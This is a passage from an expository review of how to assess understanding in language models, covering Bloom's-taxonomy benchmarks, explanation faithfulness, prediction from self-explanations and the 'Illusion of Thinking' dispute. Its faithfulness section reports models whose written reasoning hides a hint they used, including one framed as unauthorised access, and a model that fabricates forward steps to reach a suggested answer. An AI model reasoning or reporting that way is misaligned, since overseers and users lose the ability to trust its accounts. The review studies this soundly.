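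Researchers who sort existing benchmarks disagree about what they mostly test. Huber and Niklaus, whose 2025 study several of these papers cite, found that benchmarks mostly test Remember and Understand. Li and colleagues based their labelling instructions partly on that study, yet most of their questions fell under Apply or Analyze. The two teams looked at different benchmarks, which could account for some of the difference, but it is so large that the labels may not mean the same thing in both studies.

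Even a label that everyone agrees on may be wrong for a model whose training text included the answer. A student may need Level 5 reasoning to explain why Euclid's algorithm takes longest on consecutive Fibonacci numbers, but a model that was trained on the explanation may only need to recall it.

### One case at four levels

The best way to avoid comparing different subject matter is to ask about the same thing at every level. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, did this with BloomQA, a benchmark on teaching, diet and caring for people after a stroke. They had GPT-4o-mini write short scenarios in which somebody failed to follow a practice recommended in guidelines. The scenario doesn't name the practice, and the model being tested has to pick it from four or five options.

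Suppose students keep forgetting earlier material because their lecturer never gets them to recall it, which educators call retrieval practice. The four questions and the correct options would look roughly like this:

| Level | Question | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Which practice is violated? | Use retrieval practice to strengthen memory |
| Understand | Which practice explains the problem? | Without retrieval practice, students soon forgot the main ideas |
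| Apply | Which practice should the lecturer use next time? | Start each class with a short quiz |
| Analyze | Which practice fits best compared with the others? | Retrieval practice helps memory but may mean more marking |

Eight models answered all four questions about 600 scenarios in each field. Averaging their published scores gives these results, in per cent:

| Field | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
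|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62 | 56 | 49 | 74 |
| Diet | 67 | 56 | 62 | 58 |
| Caregiving | 67 | 73 | 72 | 81 |

Analyze was the easiest level in teaching and caregiving, but Remember was the easiest in diet. Chen and colleagues also found that models succeeded at a level 87 to 100% of the time after succeeding at another, but only 0 to 34% of the time after failing at another. They conclude that performance is linked across levels but doesn't follow a step-by-step hierarchy.

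Those percentages can't describe individual answers by every model. On the teaching scenarios, GPT-4o answered 87.9% of the Analyze questions and 48.2% of the Apply questions correctly. Both sets of questions covered the same 600 scenarios, so GPT-4o must have passed Analyze and failed Apply on at least 39.7% of them. It can have passed Apply on at most 55% of the scenarios where it passed Analyze. The 87% figure must therefore be an average over models and fields, or describe something broader than single questions.

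GPT-4o clearly broke the order of these questions on a large scale, but it is less clear that it broke an order of understanding. If analysis were easier than recall for the models because of how they work, one would expect the same result in diet. The wording of the options is a more likely cause. At the Analyze level, the options already list the advantages and drawbacks, which does most of the analysis for the model and gives it extra text to match against the scenario. The Remember question requires more than recall, because the model has to work out from a story what went wrong.

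Nobody gave people the four versions of the questions. If people also found Analyze the easiest in teaching, the problem would almost certainly be in the questions.

### A fair test of order

BloomQA is right to keep the content the same, but a fair test would also have to match the questions in every respect unrelated to level. Questions at higher levels may well be harder, because greater difficulty is part of the claimed order. But the size of the numbers, the obscurity of the facts, the format and the chance of guessing correctly should be the same throughout. Several people should assign the levels independently, and the researchers should discard questions on which they disagree.

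The results then have to show how a system did on each concept, because averages can hide cases where it passes a higher level but fails a lower one. The example below uses two invented systems and five algorithms. Each four-digit code shows, in order, whether the system can run the algorithm, write code for it, explain it and predict the effect of a change, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

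| Algorithm | System M | System N |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | 1111 | 1101 |
| Binary search | 1110 | 1010 |
| Sorting | 1100 | 1010 |
| Shortest path | 1000 | 1100 |
| Maximum flow | 0000 | 0100 |
| **Average at each level** | **80%, 60%, 40%, 20%** | **80%, 60%, 40%, 20%** |

System M follows the order of levels for every algorithm, but System N breaks it for four out of five and can't write code for either of the algorithms it can explain. The averages fall in the same way for both systems, so a chart of them would seem to confirm the order for both. An evaluator who heard System N explain sorting well and trusted it to write a sorting program would get a program that didn't work.

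Average scores can prove that the order is broken. If a system does better on average at a higher level than at a lower one on the same concepts, it must have passed the higher level and failed the lower one on some of them, as GPT-4o did. But averages can't prove that the order holds unless the scores are nearly all perfect or nearly all zero.

Some out-of-order patterns, in which a system fails one level but passes a higher one, will be caused by slips. A system that has mastered all four levels but answers each question correctly only 90% of the time will produce an out-of-order pattern for 26% of concepts if it is asked one question per level. With three questions per level and a pass for at least two correct answers, the rate falls to 8%. To show that a system's understanding doesn't follow the order of the levels, researchers have to find more out-of-order patterns than slips would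 produce.

A test of whether levels of understanding keep their order has to include questions at every level, whatever the results at the lower ones. Sheppert's method, DepthCharge, doesn't do this. It starts with common knowledge about a subject and moves through textbook and professional knowledge to recent research, with 30 questions at each depth. It follows up only correct answers and stops when too few lines of questioning remain. This is a sensible way to find out how far a model can keep answering follow-up questions, but the results can't be evidence for the order of the levels because the procedure assumes it. If a model fails a textbook question but could have answered a specialist question that followed from it, DepthCharge never asks the specialist question.

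None of these studies meets all the conditions. Reid and Vempala compared models with people on one algorithm at a time, but they had few students and their questions differed in difficulty. The planning benchmark and STEMVerse changed the content from level to level, and BloomQA's wording may have made the higher levels easier. PotARCin, the set of grid puzzles with five tasks for each rule, shows what a model did on each concept, but its tasks aren't meant to form a series of levels.

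The other schemes teachers use could avoid some of these problems. The SOLO taxonomy grades the structure of an answer, so nobody has to decide a question's level beforehand. But a language model tends to write long, well-connected answers whatever the question, and many would probably earn a high grade on the first attempt. A grader would have to ask about cases the answer didn't cover and check whether the model's principle gave the right result for them.

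Mayberry's interviews with trainee teachers already have much of the right design for the van Hiele levels, since they covered the same seven concepts at each level. Researchers could do the same with a model, using new questions that it can't have seen and giving them to people as well. Five questions on each of the seven concepts at each of four levels would make 140 questions. A model could answer them all many times in an afternoon, but they would be a long exam for a trainee teacher.

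## Whether a correct explanation shows understanding

Teachers ask pupils to explain their answers because a correct explanation is harder to produce by luck, or by following a memorised rule, than a correct answer. A pupil can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but can't write three correct, connected sentences about the Earth's tilt that way. Asking why also showed a teacher what Skemp's pupils thought area was. Many schemes for grading understanding rank explanations highly, including Reid and Vempala's levels for algorithms.

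A teacher who hears a good explanation may conclude that the pupil understands the subject and that the pupil got the answer in the way described. Either can be true without the other. An adult asked why 7 × 8 is 56 may draw seven rows of eight dots. She understands multiplication, but she got 56 from memory. Benny described his faulty rules accurately, but he didn't understand decimals.

A correct explanation is weaker evidence from a language model than from a pupil, both that it can apply the idea and that it does the task the way it describes. A model is trained on far more explanations than any pupil sees, so it may give a correct one that it can't apply. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to use it. And since people wrote those explanations, they describe how people do things, which may not be how the model does them.

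### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares a model's explanation with its internal computation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

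To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations side by side. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets something near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, and has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, so an estimate of 89 would have given the wrong answer, 85.

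The researchers traced this in four steps:

1. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's computation, with 30 million features, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, in place of Claude's neurons.
2. They ran the sum and worked backwards from the answer, drawing a graph of which features had influenced which.
3. They removed the features with little influence and grouped the rest by meaning. To see what an addition feature responds to, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
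4. They returned to Claude itself, suppressed one group of features at a time, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the final 9 in 59, it answered 91, though by the same logic it should have answered 92. Their account seems right in outline but not in every detail. They say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then into a small fraction of what the model is doing.

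To check whether Claude had switched to carrying because they were going to ask about its method, the researchers traced the 95 in the conversation that contained the question, and found the same features at work. Claude's explanation is therefore wrong as a report of how it got 95. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. They think it learned to do sums separately, through whatever weight adjustments made its answers more accurate, with nothing in training to make the two agree.

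More charitably, Claude may have taken the question as a request to justify the answer, as people often do, like the adult with her rows of dots. The reply would then be a good justification, but someone who wants to know how Claude adds still couldn't rely on it.

It is less clear whether the explanation shows that Claude understands addition. A pupil who described carrying so clearly would deserve credit, but Claude could have learned the description as text. Claude didn't mention that it also adds when nobody has set it a sum, which is better evidence that it has some understanding of addition. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, Claude wrote 1998 instead.

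A model's actual method matters most on problems where that method would fail. Many models write numbers digit by digit from the left, so they must choose the first digit before writing the later ones. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, a model choosing the hundreds digit would look at the tens, see that 4 + 5 makes 9, and miss the carry from the ones that turns the 3 into a 4. This method works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for longer lists. Someone who believed that such a model carried digits in the usual way would expect it to handle both.

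In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another method in three mid-sized models, which place numbers along a helix and add them much as the small network with the 113-hour clock does. A model that explains addition in a familiar way therefore may not add the way people do.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude described carrying after it had answered, so the description can't have influenced its answer of 95. Reasoning models write at length before answering, so what they write can influence the answer. Their writing is therefore more likely to be a faithful explanation, one that describes the process that produced the answer.

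Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the model's answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so calling a model simply faithful or unfaithful would be misleading.

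Another way is to look for contradictions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answers yes again when the rivers are swapped, and gives different reasoning each time. The model probably produced at least one of those arguments to fit its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

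The best-known test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer comes from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned this. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

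Which model more often disclosed using a hint depended on the hint's content. When the hint was presented as an answer the model had accessed without authorisation, Claude disclosed using it 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. The models' unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so they were not leaving the hint out to save space.

These percentages don't show that the rest of the reasoning was false. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so the test focuses on influences that are easy to leave out, as researchers at METR argued in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025). When they made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used them. Written reasoning may therefore be a good guide to long calculations but a poor one to biases.

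Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer but wrote its steps as a forward calculation. They gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate unaided, and told it that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The true value is about 0.755. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written steps led to those too. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, it reached 8 whatever they suggested.

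*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that a model's faithfulness depends on where and how it receives a cue about someone's preference. An average over one set of hints may therefore be a poor guide to the model's faithfulness when a user mentions an opinion in some other way. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds differences between what models with public weights acknowledge in their reasoning and what they acknowledge in their answers, so someone who sees only the answer may miss what the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

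Even reasoning that follows the order a teacher would hope for may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) sorted the steps that seven reasoning models wrote while solving mathematics problems. Most of the models began by remembering and understanding, went on to applying, and finished by evaluating. This describes the text well, but it doesn't establish that the steps marked "evaluate" ever changed an answer.

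There is no standard measurement of faithfulness for the newest commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports. The figures of 25% and 39% are for models from early 2025, and newer models may score higher or lower.

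### Predicting a system from its explanation

Users can't trace a model's circuits, and they mostly want to know what it will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging explanations by whether they help users predict this. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly. If the model then says that penguins can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, regardless of what the reader learned about birds.

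They call this property counterfactual simulatability and measure it as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. A reader works out what answer to each one follows from the explanation, and sets aside any question it doesn't settle.
4. The model answers the remaining questions.

The score, called precision, is the share of answers that match:

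precision = answers the reader predicted correctly / questions the explanation settled

If the explanation settles eight out of ten questions and the reader correctly predicts the answers to six of those eight, the precision is 75%. The researchers also measured generality, or how varied the settled questions are. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", even though it is false.

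GPT-4 wrote that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. This explanation sounds sensible, but when the researchers asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, GPT-4 answered no.

These are the average precision scores, in per cent, on yes-or-no questions about facts and on choosing the better of two replies to a user:

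| Task and model | Reasons first | Explains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Facts, GPT-4 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing a reply, GPT-3.5 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Choosing a reply, GPT-4 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Guessing would give about 50%. Surprisingly, writing the reasoning first made no clear difference, even though reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first. Higher accuracy doesn't always bring higher precision either. On average, the models chose the right reply less often than they got the facts right (66.7% against 75.9%), yet readers or their stand-ins predicted the choices of reply better than the factual answers.

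People were poor judges of which explanations to trust. Their ratings of how plausible each explanation was had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Different people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38, so the ratings weren't random. Training a model to give explanations that people like may make it more convincing without making it more predictable.

Some of the missing precision must be due to the readers, who often disagreed about what an explanation implied. When a model said that monkeys don't outlive people because monkeys live for about 20 years and people for 80, some readers thought this settled whether turtles outlive sharks, and others didn't. When readers had to choose between replies, they agreed so little that the researchers used GPT-4 as the reader instead.

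*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out the more serious problem that readers may predict an answer from what they already know. Even without reading GPT-4's explanation, most people would expect pork belly to be hard to find in Casablanca. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses two phases to compare predictions made before and after seeing the explanation. If a reader is right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, which is a fairer measure of its value than the 80% accuracy.

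*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also measures how much a model's explanations help a reader, in this case another model, to predict its behaviour. They helped for every model evaluated. The explanations also contained information that an outside observer didn't have, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that others lack. These results give some support for relying on explanations, and they make the addition case look less typical.

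However, an explanation can predict a system's answers without describing how it gets them. Claude's account of carrying would predict its answers to other two-digit sums well, because carrying gives the right answers and Claude usually does too. The claim that it looked up every sum in a table would also predict them well. The more accurate a system is, the less its correct answers help us identify the true explanation. Its mistakes are more useful evidence. Benny was clearly using his own rules, because they predicted wrong answers that nobody would have guessed from knowing decimals.

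An evaluator can still use a system's explanation as Erlwanger used Benny's, as a source of further questions. If the system answers a range of them correctly, that is good evidence that it can use the principle it stated, even if it reached its first answer in a different way.

### Concepts that are hard to put into words

Someone may also understand a thing without being able to explain it. Wittgenstein asked his readers to describe the aroma of coffee, and most people who would recognise it can't describe it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tried to measure how much of a concept one language model can convey to another in words.

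In one test, researchers give a model, the transmitter, a prompt describing a concept, such as a joke that ends with a surprise. The transmitter labels jokes as examples or non-examples. A second model, the receiver, sees the jokes and labels but not the prompt, and has to write a prompt that would produce the same labels. The researchers then use both prompts to label new jokes and measure how much one set of labels reveals about the other. Comparing the two prompts directly would be less reliable, because the receiver might use the right words without being able to apply them.

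The researchers optimised the transmitter's prompts and tested 1,270 concepts with pairs drawn from 14 models, which ranged from 1.2 to 73 billion weights. The concepts came from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review. As a benchmark, they used simple rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They fitted a curve to each concept to see how transmission improved as models became more capable:

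- 321 concepts already reached the benchmark. They tended to depend on one part of a text, like a punchline.
- 884 were still improving with the strongest models in the study. Many depended on a whole text, like the consistency of an imaginary world.
- 65 levelled off below it. These more often concerned identity and social groups, like a community's in-jokes.

Showing the models examples hardly helped with the 65 concepts that levelled off, and even GPT-5.6, which is far stronger than the 14 models, scored below the benchmark on all of them. The result for the 884 concepts with rising curves is uncertain, because those curves could still level off later. The sorting of concepts is also unreliable for some of them. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 concepts had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group.

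A high score doesn't prove that the models have the right concept, since they may agree on a wrong one. A low score may mean that the transmitter never had the concept, or that it did but the receiver couldn't state it. The researchers suspect that the transmitter never had the 65 concepts, since neither examples nor further training made much difference.

They also searched for studies of whether people agree about these concepts, and found some for 37 of the 65. People agreed at least moderately on 28 of those 37. For example, trained annotators mostly agreed about whom a dark joke was making fun of. These results are not quite comparable with the receiver's, because the annotators had to apply the concept and the receiver had to put it into words. People who agree about a joke may be relying on something that none of them could explain, and an evaluator who marked them on their explanations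 would then underestimate how well they understand jokes.

### How well people explain themselves

Long before anyone tested a language model, psychologists had found that people misreport their reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in 1977. In one of their own experiments, people memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, someone who had learnt "ocean–moon" was more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Such pairs raised the share of people who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked for reasons, people hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

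In another experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out their reasons from shared beliefs about what usually influences a choice. In several studies, outsiders who had only read about the situation suggested much the same reasons as the people who had been in it.

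This resembles a model that follows a hint and gives a respectable argument for its answer, and also Claude's account of addition, which describes the usual method. But Nisbett and Wilson were writing about influences that people hadn't noticed. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can report more reliably on the steps they are attending to as they solve a problem. For example, someone who writes a small 1 above the tens while adding on paper did carry the 1. METR's result with complicated hints is similar, since the models' reports were most reliable when the models had to do the work in writing.

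In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments in which people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then wrote a step-by-step account of how one worked. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. The effect was much weaker for procedures, such as how to make something, and for the plots of films. The researchers suggested that people mistake being able to see a device's parts for knowing how they work together.

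People also overrate what they know, so a confident claim to understand is weak evidence from anyone. But trying to explain something can expose the gap, at least to the person explaining. Someone who doesn't know how a zip works tends to stop halfway through the explanation, and a teacher can see where. A language model trained on many accounts of zips can usually keep writing fluently, so an examiner is less likely to notice where its knowledge runs out.

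People and machines are therefore in a similar position when they report why they did something, but not when an explanation is used as evidence of what they know. Teachers know roughly what else a pupil who can explain fractions can do, but nobody knows that about a new model. It is easier, however, to check why a model gave an answer. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people, because a person can choose a detergent for the first time only once. An evaluator can give a model the same question a thousand times, with and without the hint, and find out what changed its answer without relying on its explanation.

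## Whether failure shows a lack of understanding

When a good pupil does badly in an exam, a teacher usually asks what went wrong before deciding that the pupil doesn't know the subject. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers rarely do this for language models. They look hard for hidden reasons behind a model's success, such as memorised answers, but tend to take its failure as proof that it lacks the ability. Psychologists who study people are cautious both about inferring ability from success and about inferring a lack of it from failure.

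Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers who are hard on machines have a reasonable motive. These researchers don't want to credit machines with human qualities the machines don't have, and strictness seems a safe way to avoid that. But an evaluator who underrates a system has still made a mistake, and may give a capable system fewer safeguards than it needs.

### Anthropocentric bias

Anthropocentric bias means judging machines by human standards without a good reason. Millière and Rathkopf describe two kinds. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a system that fails a test of some competence must lack it, even though something unrelated might have caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is assuming that a machine's success doesn't count if its method differs from a person's. For example, someone might say that Claude can't really add because it combines a rough estimate with a memorised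 last digit. Millière and Rathkopf instead judge a method by how widely it works.

They give three kinds of unrelated cause for a model's failure:

- The task makes an extra demand. A child may know the answer but not understand the question.
- The model has too little computation. In one test, a model had to work out what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars. An experimental model that can repeat part of its computation chose "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.
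- Another mechanism interferes. The small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock had a good method before it stopped relying on memorised sums.

The obvious objection to blaming failures on the test is that somebody can always think of another excuse. If every failure is the fault of the test, no result could count against a claim of competence, even the claim that a stone understands calculus but has no way to write down the answers.

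An explanation of a model's failure that doesn't involve a lack of understanding is worth taking seriously only if it predicts something. For example, models did well on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABD, what does MNO change to?", but worse when Lewis and Mitchell put the letters of the alphabet in a new order. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting the positions of letters, which models did badly without a tool such as a program. If they are right, a model that can count with a program should solve the new puzzles. If it still fails, difficulty with counting can't explain the failure.

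An evaluator who keeps changing the prompt after a model fails can also find one that succeeds by chance. Suppose a model guesses on a test of 50 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator tries 20 wordings of the prompt. If the guesses are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 63%, which looks like a hidden ability. The evaluator should therefore test the best prompt again on new questions.

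### Probabilities and answers

Some of the best evidence of hidden competence comes from comparing a model's answers with the probabilities it gives to different words. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes this comparison for six models, none of them later than GPT-3.5. In one task, the model had to choose between "arrow" and "interview" as the end of "The archer released the". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two words after the unfinished sentence, and separately asked it which word was more likely to come next.

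Hu and Levy found that, with a few exceptions, models did best when judged by the probabilities they assigned to plain sentences. The less a question resembled continuing a sentence, the less its results agreed with those probabilities. They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a model's failures are failures of competence, because people who slip up can recover if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a model. This is a fair point about models that have to answer at once, but it is much weaker for models that can write out their reasoning first.

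*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examines whether extra demands hurt weaker models' performance more, as they do with younger children. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They compared measuring a model's probabilities with asking it for an answer, and letting it choose from a list with having it produce an answer unaided. The gap in performance between the easier and harder methods was generally larger for smaller models. They also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the easier methods revealed its abilities earlier.

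Guessing could explain part of this gap. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. A model that knew nothing would choose correctly between those two answers half the time but would hardly ever produce $1.50 by itself, so it would seem to have a hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the gap in grammar, because both methods offered two options. That gap also tended to be smaller in larger models, though this result was only just statistically significant.

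Hu and Frank point out that removing an extra demand is not the same as making a test more lenient. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Putting the same sums into a story adds a demand that isn't arithmetic, so removing the story gives a better measurement of arithmetic.

More recent models still show a gap between probabilities and answers, but it varies a lot. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of models on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair contained a mistake in agreement, such as "the system act". For models trained to follow instructions, the researchers subtracted accuracy on direct questions from accuracy measured by probabilities, and called the difference the inarticulate gap. These are the gaps for two sizes of Google's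 Gemma 3, in percentage points:

| Amount of web text in the language | 1 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Most (7 languages, including English) | 22.8 | 3.8 |
| High (38 languages) | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Little or none (36 languages) | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Even when judged by its probabilities, the larger model was right only 62% of the time in the bottom row's languages, where guessing would give 50%. It had little knowledge that its answers could fail to show, so the small gaps in that row don't mean that the models' answers could show all their knowledge.

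The gap also depends on who made the model. Among the largest models in each family, it was 21.9 points for Llama 3 and −6.2 for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 was right 82.3% of the time when asked and 76.1% by its probabilities, so an evaluator who always trusted probabilities over answers would have underrated it. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the same model scored 85.6% by probabilities. The format may have contributed to the drop, because the trained version received the sentences in a chat format and the earlier one received them as plain text.

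When Chen and Jumelet put a short statement in the same language before each sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", accuracy rose mainly in languages with little web text. They switched off the models' reasoning, so their results don't show how much of the gap would remain if the models reasoned before answering.

Tests of a model's internals can give even higher scores. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports scores on syntax of 97% with probes and 56.1% with direct questions, though a probe may find information that the model never uses. Even when the model does use it, whether failure on direct questions matters depends on what is being claimed about the model, because a model whose knowledge of grammar shows only in its probabilities would still be a poor proofreader.

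### Giving machines the conditions people had

Comparisons between AI systems and people can be unfair in ways that are easy to miss. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues that used sentences with nested clauses, such as "The key that the men who the dog likes hold is rusty." People did better than language models at tracking which noun each verb must agree with.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he gave the models a prompt with a few examples to match that help, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those people had been tested on.

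The examples seem unlikely to have taught the models the grammar, since a few sentences are very little to learn nested grammar from. The people had practised too, so an objection that the models learned from the examples would also apply to them. The original comparison had measured the effect of practice along with the difference between people and models.

Even a fair test may not show which competence a model lacks. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) gave five models the same questions about the same articles and changed only the language of the article. The models always answered in English, and their answers were scored by how many words they shared with a reference answer. On average, scores were about 17% lower when the articles were in 16 other languages than when they were in English.

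A model that answers correctly from the English article and wrongly from the Swahili one probably has trouble with Swahili. Its mistake is weak evidence that it can't understand the subject of the article. But someone who needs answers about Swahili documents has good reason to count it as a failure. (The size of the drop is uncertain, since the word-overlap scores agreed only weakly with people's judgements of the answers.)

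### The Illusion of Thinking

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell what a failure means. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The researchers, who work at Apple, used these puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
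- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue counters in a row with one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

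The Tower of Hanoi shows why a longer answer need not mean a harder problem. To move a stack of n discs, you move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1

The same short rule solves every size, but each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The table is based on an estimate of ten tokens per move and a hypothetical solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

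| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0% |

This solver understands the puzzle equally well in every row. An evaluator who saw only the last column might think that the solver stopped understanding the puzzle at around ten discs.

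The estimate of ten tokens per move comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply in which Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He argued that the tests failed to separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to write out a long answer. He quoted a model that stopped partway through a list "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens.

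He also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds k people can get at most 2k − 1 pairs across when k is less than 4. The limit for a three-person boat is therefore five pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had used one for six pairs and more. A model that correctly said these puzzles had no solution would have got no marks for them.

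In Blocks World, models were told to find the shortest solution, but any valid solution was marked correct. Finding the shortest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder task than it needed to.

### What survived the replies

The impossible puzzles show nothing about the models, but Claude also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. It made its first mistake as early as the fourth move, so running out of space for its answer can't explain the failure either.

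Output limits don't explain most of the Tower of Hanoi failures. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models had to write out all the moves again at every step, and so would run out of space at about seven discs. He dropped this assumption after readers pointed out the error. By his revised estimate, the full list of moves for 12 discs fits into 64,000 tokens, yet most models failed before nine discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports Tower of Hanoi tests in which no model reached its 30,000-token limit.

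Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early. Some probably did, but stopping early would leave a list unfinished and wouldn't explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 50 of 255.

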